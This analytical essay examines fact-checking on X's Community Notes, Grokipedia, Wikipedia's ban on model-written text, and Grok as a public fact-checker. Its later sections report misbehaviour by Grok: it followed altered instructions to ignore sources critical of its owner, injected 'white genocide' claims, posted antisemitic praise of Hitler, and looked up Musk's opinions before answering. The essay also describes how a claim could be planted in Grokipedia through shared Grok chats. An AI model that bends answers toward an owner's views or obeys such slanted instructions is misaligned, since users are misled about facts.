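DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim and eight defended it, and X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of raters doesn't explain the result. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. The raters' motives are unknown, and some may honestly have distrusted the county's figures. Either way, people who saw the posts saw no correction. The rule also kept the eight false notes from appearing, but this did little good because the posts already made the same false claim.

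X can also stop showing a note after displaying it. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes between December 2022 and the summer of 2024, and 30.2 per cent later disappeared. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became visible. Contributors with viewpoints similar to the writer's rated the note up, while those with opposing viewpoints rated it down. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. Some disappearances are corrections, since later verdicts use more ratings, but the researchers' analysis suggests that hostile raters account for a substantial share.

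Some of the hostility is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a story that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. The note qualified after about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status within about a day. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals by the same channel and one other.

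The bridging rule protects X well against a faction that wants to push its own notes through, because that faction's approval counts for little without support from the other side. It gives much less protection against a faction that only wants to stop notes, because people can still prevent agreement about the facts after losing the argument over them.

### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025 X has let outside developers and its own team run AI programs that propose notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written, and contributors rate them under the same rule as human notes. Before contributors see anything a new program writes, it must pass automatic checks on its last 50 drafts for working links, abusive language and expressions of opinion. Programs whose notes do well may then submit up to 500 a day.

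X's own AI program, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. By September the daily number of displayed notes was 86 per cent higher than a year earlier. On 42 per cent of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of X's language model Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. The program also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, and the program used only 22 per cent of all ratings. But X trained it to predict whether raters will approve a note, not whether the note is accurate. It will therefore probably not attempt notes like the ones about Pratt's votes, which raters are unlikely to approve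 however clear the facts are.

In the best independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human notes. The comparison was unfair to the AI because X's rules made the AI wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

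When Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about ten points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as less biased and better sourced. The AI therefore wrote better notes than the average volunteer, but most of its advantage came from neutral and left-leaning raters, and the bridging rule requires support from both sides.

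DiResta describes similar limits in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many government websites block automated visitors, so her program often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published. She also found that accurate, neutrally worded notes on strongly partisan subjects often did not appear. An AI can write more notes faster, but it can't create the agreement across political sides that a note needs in order to appear.

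One of X's AI tools made a mistake when it drafted a note on the Pratt rumour. It correctly confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but did not check whether the votes were really missing. The tool later corrected the text. Raters had not approved the mistaken version, but they did not approve the accurate notes either.

### Meta's version

Meta's *Community Notes*, a page of rules last updated in September 2026, describes nearly the same method for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Contributors write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and a note appears if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Later ratings can remove a note during the first two weeks, but after that its status is fixed.

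Unlike a "False" rating under the old fact-checking programme, a note doesn't reduce the number of people who see the post. This removes a reason for complaint, but it also removes much of the protection for people who would never have seen the post under the old programme.

Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. However, in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025, and found notes on only 3.0 per cent, compared with 20.5 per cent on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its system is newer and needs time. Its contributors may also choose to correct different posts, so the comparison is better evidence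 about which claims go uncorrected than about how many do.

The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections since Meta dropped its American fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that contributors did correct politicians but behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. Meta is testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, where it plans to end its work with fact-checkers once it is confident that the notes work well.

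### Claims on which the sides share no ground

Requiring agreement across political sides works best when both sides share a way of settling the question. Conservatives and liberals both lose money to scams, and both can see that a web address is fake. They have no comparable way to settle whether abortion is wrong. A note giving a verdict on that would almost certainly fail to win agreement from both sides, and it probably should fail, because half of a platform's users have no special right to correct the other half's morals.

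X treats the moral claim and the false vote count in the same way. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, everyone thought it was bad, or the raters split along party lines. The absence of a note may even mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the others look more accurate. X could announce that its raters disagree about a post, but then a determined group could make any true post look doubtful by writing notes against it.

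The rule also depends on which disagreements the software measures. It gives every rater a single viewpoint number, which mostly reflects the main political divide. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second number improved predictions of ratings that had not been used to fit the model. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second measure, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Requiring agreement on both measures would make the rule even stricter, while accepting agreement on either would let through notes that people who distrust institutions reject.

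A large group outside the main political divide can therefore still stop a note by rating it down, but a small religious minority cannot. Suppose a note on a post about Muhammad includes a painting of him. If non-Muslims on the left and the right find it helpful, the note can appear even if most Muslim raters object, because they are too few to change its score much. The software would correctly count this as agreement between left and right, but the Muslims who object most strongly are not one of the two sides it compares.

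X therefore has to decide what counts as a side and how much agreement is enough, but not whether a note is true. Those choices settle less of a dispute in advance than a list of reliable sources does, and anyone can inspect them because X publishes the code and the ratings. Contributors still depend on older sources for their evidence. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, at least a quarter of proposed notes cited established news outlets, 8.9 per cent cited Wikipedia and 3.5 per cent cited professional fact-checkers. A reader who distrusts all three may reject a note even if they accept the procedure.

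## Language models as encyclopedia writers

On X, AI programs draft short notes and people decide which ones appear. Language models can also edit or write whole encyclopedia articles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. xAI's model, Grok, wrote the articles or adapted them from Wikipedia. In one experiment, readers usually found a model's rewrites more neutral than an editor's, although models were poor at identifying which sentences Wikipedia's editors would consider biased. English Wikipedia banned model-written text in March 2026.

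### Giving a model Wikipedia's policy

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could do two parts of a Wikipedia editor's job, spotting biased wording and repairing it. They used pairs of passages from Wikipedia's history, each containing a version that an editor had marked as breaking the neutrality policy and the version the editor replaced it with. The bias lay in the wording, so detecting it required no outside knowledge. The test therefore left out judgments of due weight, which require knowing what the sources say.

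In the first task, three models labelled passages as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The models averaged 58 per cent, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 64 per cent. Including Wikipedia's full guidelines in the instructions, rather than a minimal definition of neutrality, made no statistically significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the passages biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias. Since the passages and instructions were the same, training had evidently given the models different standards of neutrality, which the guidelines did little to change.

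The models also relied heavily on loaded words to identify bias. One neutral passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 marked the passage as biased for stating an opinion as fact, but the passage attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as the policy requires.

The task is hard for people too. In an earlier study, crowdworkers identified the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37 per cent of the time. The scoring also treats one editor's decision as the right answer, so some of the models' answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

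For the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four sets of instructions. It removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 per cent of its removals matched theirs. Leaving aside common words such as "the", it made about 14 word changes per passage, compared with fewer than four by the editors. GPT-4 mostly added words, whereas editors mostly deleted them. In one passage where an editor had deleted only "unfortunately", GPT-4 also changed much of the rest. Telling it to change no more than necessary helped, but it then missed more of the words that editors had removed.

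### Why readers and editors disagreed

The researchers then showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by a Wikipedia editor, without saying which was which. Participants judged the AI's version more neutral about 70 per cent of the time and more fluent 61 per cent of the time. In a smaller follow-up, participants could also call the two versions comparable. They did so in 21 per cent of cases, but still preferred the AI's version by a similar margin.

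Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 also tidied the grammar and style, and smooth writing can sound impartial. Readers judge mainly by how a sentence sounds, but an editor also has to check that the cited source supports every word, so each word a model adds means more checking. The Signpost's reviewer suggested that editors also limit their changes to a colleague's writing because this helps to keep the peace. A rewrite can therefore seem neutral to the public but still break the norm as editors understand it, if it adds something the source doesn't support or changes text that was not in dispute.

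The readers' judgment had some basis, however. One biased passage said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is worse. One of GPT-4's versions was "claims to treat", which most readers would probably consider more careful, but Wikipedia's style manual advises caution with "claim" because the word can suggest that the speaker shouldn't be believed. In another case, an editor deleted "noted" before "photographer", while GPT-4 replaced it with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

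ChatGPT 3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the experiment used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Newer models would probably do better, particularly on sentences like the one about the advertisement.

In the closest recent test, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four newer models to rate articles on 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. The ratings ran from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", with "neutral" in the middle. The test didn't compare the ratings with editors' decisions, so it can't show how much better the newer models do.

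| Model giving the rating | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% |

All four models, even Grok, which writes Grokipedia, rated it less neutral than Wikipedia. But the ratings differed far more between models than between the two encyclopedias. A politician who complained about his article would get a very different answer from Claude than from DeepSeek, though both had the same definition of neutrality.

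The researchers also repeated part of the test without the definition, and 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as evidence that Wikipedia's definition did not favour Wikipedia. The result also suggests that newer models still largely apply their own standard of neutrality, although some of the agreement was inevitable because three of the four models rated most articles neutral anyway.

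### How Grokipedia makes and corrects its articles

Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. According to Musk, programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

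In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. Fifty-six per cent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and most of these had changed little. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Grok had rewritten articles on contested subjects much more heavily. Of the articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93 per cent had no notice, and on average they differed more from Wikipedia's versions than other articles did.

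Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest a correction on a form, and Grok decides whether to accept it. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the typical decision at first took about three minutes. Grok also proposes changes to its own articles, and its automated accounts made 57.8 per cent of the requests in the study's sample.

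In March 2026 Grok apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia. The public log then listed many accepted corrections as "rejected", even where the article still contained them. Around 24 April the system stopped processing corrections. By August about 13,000 suggestions were pending, including requests to add that SpaceX, another Musk company, had sold shares to the public in June. Updates resumed in late September.

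On Wikipedia, an editor who loses an argument can read what the winners said and try again with better sources. People could complain about the Gaza article because the votes and the closer's reasoning were public. On Grokipedia, readers see only whether Grok accepted a suggestion, and during the freeze they couldn't see that either.

Because Grok makes the decisions, an organised group can't recruit new people to outvote it. But the logs contain attempts to slant articles, and a persistent user can keep submitting requests. Thirteen people made 42.6 per cent of all human requests. The company can also change Grok's instructions, which would affect every article at once.

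### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the two encyclopedias' sources, using Wikipedia editors' own list of reliable, unreliable and blacklisted ones.

| At Grokipedia's launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
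| News outlets among the 100 most-cited sites | 40 | 29 |
| Academic sites among the 100 most-cited sites | 2 | 19 |

Grokipedia cited a blacklisted source in 21.7 per cent of its articles on controversial subjects. The site as a whole had 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that Wikipedia doesn't cite.

A supporter of Grokipedia could object that the comparison uses Wikipedia's list, since the site exists because Musk and others reject Wikipedia's choice of sources. Triedman also does contract work for an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation. But the researchers repeated the comparison with ratings that other scholars had compiled from several outside assessments of news sites. The least reliable sites made up only 0.03 per cent of Grokipedia's citations, but this was three times their share on Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite,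 and Grokipedia's greater use of academic sources counts in its favour.

Grok also cited itself. The researchers found 1,050 links in the encyclopedia to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared on X. One supported a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. The user had begun that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's answer ended by calling some of the material "speculative". The encyclopedia repeated a claim from the conversation without mentioning the user's request. Anyone could try to plant a claim by getting Grok to write it, sharing the conversation on X and waiting for the encyclopedia to cite it.

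### Politicians' biographies

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. They used software to estimate, for every sentence, how likely the author is to support conservatives and how likely the author is to support liberals. They defined an article's "lean" as its average conservative score minus its average liberal score, then subtracted Wikipedia's lean from Grokipedia's to see how far each politician's biography had shifted.

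At first the results look like a plain bias towards Republicans. In February 2026, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies leaned more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, with an average shift of 0.126. Among Democrats the figure was 53 per cent, and the average shift was close to zero.

The researchers then compared the biographies with the politicians' votes in Congress, which political scientists use to place members on a scale from roughly −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Of the politicians, 1,022 had a score. On both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's votes were, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. For each point on the scale, the author's apparent lean rose about twice as much on Grokipedia (0.437) as on Wikipedia (0.210).

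The expected shift for any politician is the difference between the two lines, or 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

| Voting record | Score | Expected shift on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | −0.6 | 0.07 to the left |
| Moderately liberal | −0.3 | None |
| Moderately conservative | +0.3 | 0.14 to the right |
| Very conservative | +0.6 | 0.20 to the right |

How far Grok shifts a politician depends on their voting record, even within each party. Democrats average about zero because the most liberal move left and the more moderate move right. If Grok simply favoured Republicans, it would shift them all by about the same amount, however they voted. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates how far apart politicians are rather than favouring a party.

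That conclusion is mostly right but slightly too generous. The very conservative politician in the table moves about three times as far as the very liberal one, and a politician at zero also moves right. The study measures only the difference between the two sets of biographies, so whether this amounts to a conservative bias depends on where the true centre of the scale is and whether Wikipedia's biographies were neutral to begin with.

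Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may describe each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia reports that he signed it, while Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The description is accurate, but "pro-life" is the label that opponents of abortion chose for themselves. The software rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly written by a supporter of conservatives, and Wikipedia's as almost certainly not.

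The example also shows that the software can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing his views. A biography that said more about DeWine's opposition to abortion might score as more conservative even if it attributed every opinion to him. A separate count of words gives some support to the idea of a supporter's voice. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans, but the count found no similar increase for Democrats.

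An encyclopedia written this way would satisfy symmetry, because it would treat a liberal and a conservative alike. But it wouldn't be neutral in Wikipedia's sense, just as authorised biographies don't become neutral because every party has one.

Musk's own politics don't seem to explain the pattern. His political action committee spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies had shifted only slightly further right than those of 31 others in similarly contested races, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the test rules out a large favour to his candidates but not a small one.

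Vlahos and colleagues did find a tilt. They studied articles about politicians who had served in governments around the world, and measured how favourable each article was to its subject, not how conservative its author seemed. Grokipedia was more favourable to members of economically right-wing parties and less favourable to members of parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to the second group, which gives some support to Musk's complaint that it leans liberal. But a politician's ideology affected his portrayal much more on Grokipedia, where it explained 22 per cent of the variation in ratings, than on Wikipedia, where it explained 6 per cent.

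### Critics and defenders

DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, calls Grokipedia the "teach the controversy" encyclopedia. Her example is its article on vaccines and autism, which gives prominence to people whose papers were retracted and doesn't make clear that vaccines don't cause autism. Wikipedia's early articles on fringe subjects often had the same fault. On other subjects, Grokipedia gives its own verdict. At launch, its article on media bias in the United States defined the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major outlets, which many media scholars dispute.

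Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's two articles about him for *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). One merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. He counted 32 errors in the other, which runs to 5,600 words and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Only seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented. His Wikipedia article has 700 words and no errors.

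Adair also makes the best case for Grokipedia. Its article about him includes criticism of his work, which his Wikipedia article does not. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from how well AI finds information in obscure places and adds balance where an article lacks it. His praise is somewhat more credible because few people would ask for more criticism of themselves in an encyclopedia. Larry Sanger found correct information in his Grokipedia entry that was missing from his Wikipedia article, along with fabricated claims. DiResta and Robertson describe many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well structured.

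With these strengths, a model could be useful as a researcher whose findings an editor checks. Grokipedia instead publishes the model's findings directly, and other AI systems pass them on. An analysis from March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI and similar services, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

### Wikipedia's rule against model-written text

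On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted to ban using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz gives the result as 40 to 2. The previous rule covered only new articles generated from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, or to translate an article if they know the other language well enough to check the result.

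Wikipedia's official reason for banning AI-generated articles is that model-written text often breaks its core content policies. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, the rule requires caution even for simple corrections, because a model may make changes that the editor didn't request and leave a sentence claiming more than its sources do. GPT-4's extra changes in the 2024 experiment created the same risk.

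The other main reason was the amount of work for volunteers, who may need an hour to check the citations on a page that a model can produce in seconds. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, warned that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

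Lebleu, who wrote the rule, also started a project that encourages editors to use AI tools responsibly, according to The Wikipedian's *Paris Syndrome* (2026). Some editors want a stricter rule, and the German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban with almost two-thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Better models would weaken the argument about errors and might reduce the work of checking. But Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". His objection is partly about who writes the encyclopedia, so improving a model's accuracy or tone could not fully meet it. The readers in the 2024 experiment did not know which rewrites came from a model, so their preference doesn't show whether they would share his objection.

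The ban is also hard to enforce. Some people write like a language model, and Quartz reports that the guidelines warn reviewers not to act on style alone. Reviewers therefore often have to find a more definite fault, such as a citation that doesn't support its sentence, and this is slow work that editors had hoped to avoid.

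## Grok as a public fact-checker on X

X began letting users call on its chatbot, Grok, to check posts in public a year before Wikipedia's editors banned model-written articles. Anyone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and the chatbot answers underneath. Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers nearly as often as the fact-checkers' verdicts match one another. But Elon Musk, its owner, has publicly promised to change answers he disliked, and in 2025 several changes to Grok's instructions altered its answers about politics and race.

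### How Grok produces a reply

Grok's reply depends first on the model's training, which gives it general knowledge and habits. xAI also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. In the version published in May 2025, xAI told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Grok can then search the web and recent posts on X before writing its answer, which is often under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025) for PolitiFact. A well-trained model may still answer badly if it is instructed to distrust good sources, or if its search finds only a false rumour.

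Checking posts with Grok became easier in March 2026, when Musk announced that users could check any post with one tap on the Grok logo, according to Basenor's *Grok Can Now Fact-Check Any X Post* (2026).

### What users ask

The largest study of these exchanges is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). It covers English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own bot on X, between February and September 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives the study's latest count as 1,555,275 requests. In an earlier version of the study, such requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

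*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a higher share, 17.8 per cent, in 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. The study included every language and used a language model to judge what each user wanted, so the two shares are not directly comparable. About a tenth of the exchanges were jokes, and 76.8 per cent of users asked Grok something only once.

Wack and Warren sampled a tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true". They collected 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million over the two months. Almost nine in ten of the requests that Grok answered asked whether a factual claim was true, and only about 2 per cent of the posts users asked about were on religion and identity. The study is therefore a poor guide to how Grok handles moral or religious questions.

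Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. Professional fact-checkers rate as true only about 8 per cent of the claims they check, and X never displays a Community Note that merely confirms a post. Someone who doubts a true statement can therefore get confirmation from Grok, which the older systems rarely give. Because users choose the posts Grok checks, xAI avoids the complaint Meta's fact-checkers faced about which claims they picked.

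Grok is also much faster than Community Notes. Its typical reply took 59 seconds, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the posts users asked Grok about, 3.3 per cent had a displayed note. But only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, which a reader can't check.

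Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who found that contributors wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. Other changes at X could have contributed. If the effect is real, some users are replacing Community Notes, where a note needs approval from both political sides, with Grok, which answers without that approval.

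### How often Grok agrees with others

Renault and colleagues first compared Grok with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In the latest version of the study, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 per cent. The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, although both samples are small.

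When two trained people often disagree about a post, there may be no obvious right answer, so these figures don't mean that Grok is wrong four times in ten. Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would, which is a good result, though the standard is fairly low. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did better than the bot on X, so the bot's answers may fall short of what the underlying model can do.

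Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had checked on X. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false. When Wack and Warren looked only at Grok's clear verdicts and at claims that Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. As with PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*, much of the disagreement is about claims in the middle of the scale.

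Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity users. Users from both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated the Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by the models made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Some participants were evidently judging Grok itself as well as its evidence. Musk's politics are a likely reason, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

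### The instruction changes of 2025

Four times in 2025, xAI had to explain why Grok was behaving strangely on a sensitive subject.

| When | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | xAI's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignored sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee added the instruction, thinking it would help | Removed it |
| May | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" | Began publishing its system prompts and promised stricter review |
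| Early July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update brought back old instructions | Took Grok offline and removed the old code |
| Mid-July | Looked up Musk's opinions before answering | The model was trying to match its company's views | Changed the instructions |

In February, users discovered the instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said Musk had not been involved. The instruction protected Musk from an unflattering answer, but that doesn't show he asked for it, since employees may try to please an owner without being told to.

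In the May episode, one user asked whether a report about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly debated", and cited campaigners on one side and South African courts on the other. Czopek notes that there is no evidence that the state sponsored or organised killings. Grok attributed both views but still created a false balance.

The causes of the Hitler posts are harder to separate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. The antisemitic posts followed on 8 July. xAI's apology, quoted at length in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, blamed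 a different update, active for 16 hours, which made Grok susceptible to extremist views in the posts it was answering. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI stressed that the underlying model was not the cause, which means a few lines of text and code were enough to produce the posts.

Publishing the prompts was an improvement, but the published history was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison found that it lacked an instruction xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

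Willison also documented the searches for Musk's opinions, which began with a new model, Grok 4. When he asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when the question was about the best type of mango. Willison (2025) thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave a similar account, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for its company's. Evidently, an owner's views can influence a model without anyone instructing it to follow them.

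### Answers that changed after Musk objected

In June 2025 a user asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", but added that left-wing violence was rising and that definitions varied. Musk replied, "Major fail, as this is objectively false." He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it (The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* quotes both replies).

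The *New York Times* later tested Grok under successive versions of its published instructions, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok declined to say which side was more violent without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May instructions, but answered under the 6 July version that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". The change moved Grok's answer away from the evidence, since Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier since at least 2001.

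Musk's objection, his promise, the new instructions and the different answer are all on record, but it is an inference that he ordered the instructions because of this exchange. The inference is reasonable, because he had promised a change and one followed within three weeks. However, the new instructions were general and did not mention political violence, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

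The link is closer in a second case. In July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and wrote, "Will fix in the morning." The next day, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Musk has long been concerned about low birth rates. Exactly what xAI changed is less clear. Brookings thinks Grok's political shifts probably came from further training, while the *Times* attributed them to instructions.

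The question about threats also has no factual answer, so Musk was not correcting a factual error. Ranking misinformation against low birth rates requires deciding what matters most about a civilisation. Users got a different value judgement overnight, with no new argument for it, and could not tell from the new answer that Musk had disliked the old one.

Musk's control over Grok's answers was far from complete, however. By 11 July, more than half of the answers in the *Times* test had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). A version for businesses, which ran without the public bot's instructions, gave more neutral answers.

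### One arbiter with a visible owner

People in an argument use Grok selectively, and they can keep asking chatbots until they get an answer they want to quote. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted genuine photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on the floor in Los Angeles. Grok cast doubt on them, and a user cited its answer to accuse Newsom of sharing fakes, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported on a dispute over education in two states. Grok and Perplexity both supported a claim in the dispute, but another user reworded the question and got a different response from Perplexity.

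A single mistaken reply usually does little damage. Bobek and colleagues found that the typical reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. The greater danger is that many people ask the same model the same question. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). A panel of fact-checkers might have disagreed about the picture, and their disagreement would have warned readers. A faulty instruction can have even wider effects because it affects conversations on every subject, as the baseball question showed.

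Being able to change Grok quickly also has advantages. xAI removed the instructions behind the Hitler posts within a day, whereas Wikipedia's editors took more than two months to rename the Gaza article. But those editors had to give reasons that their opponents could answer, and Musk did not have to. On 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI restored a prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" answers. Users could not vote on either change or appeal it.

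### Whether Grok has some independence

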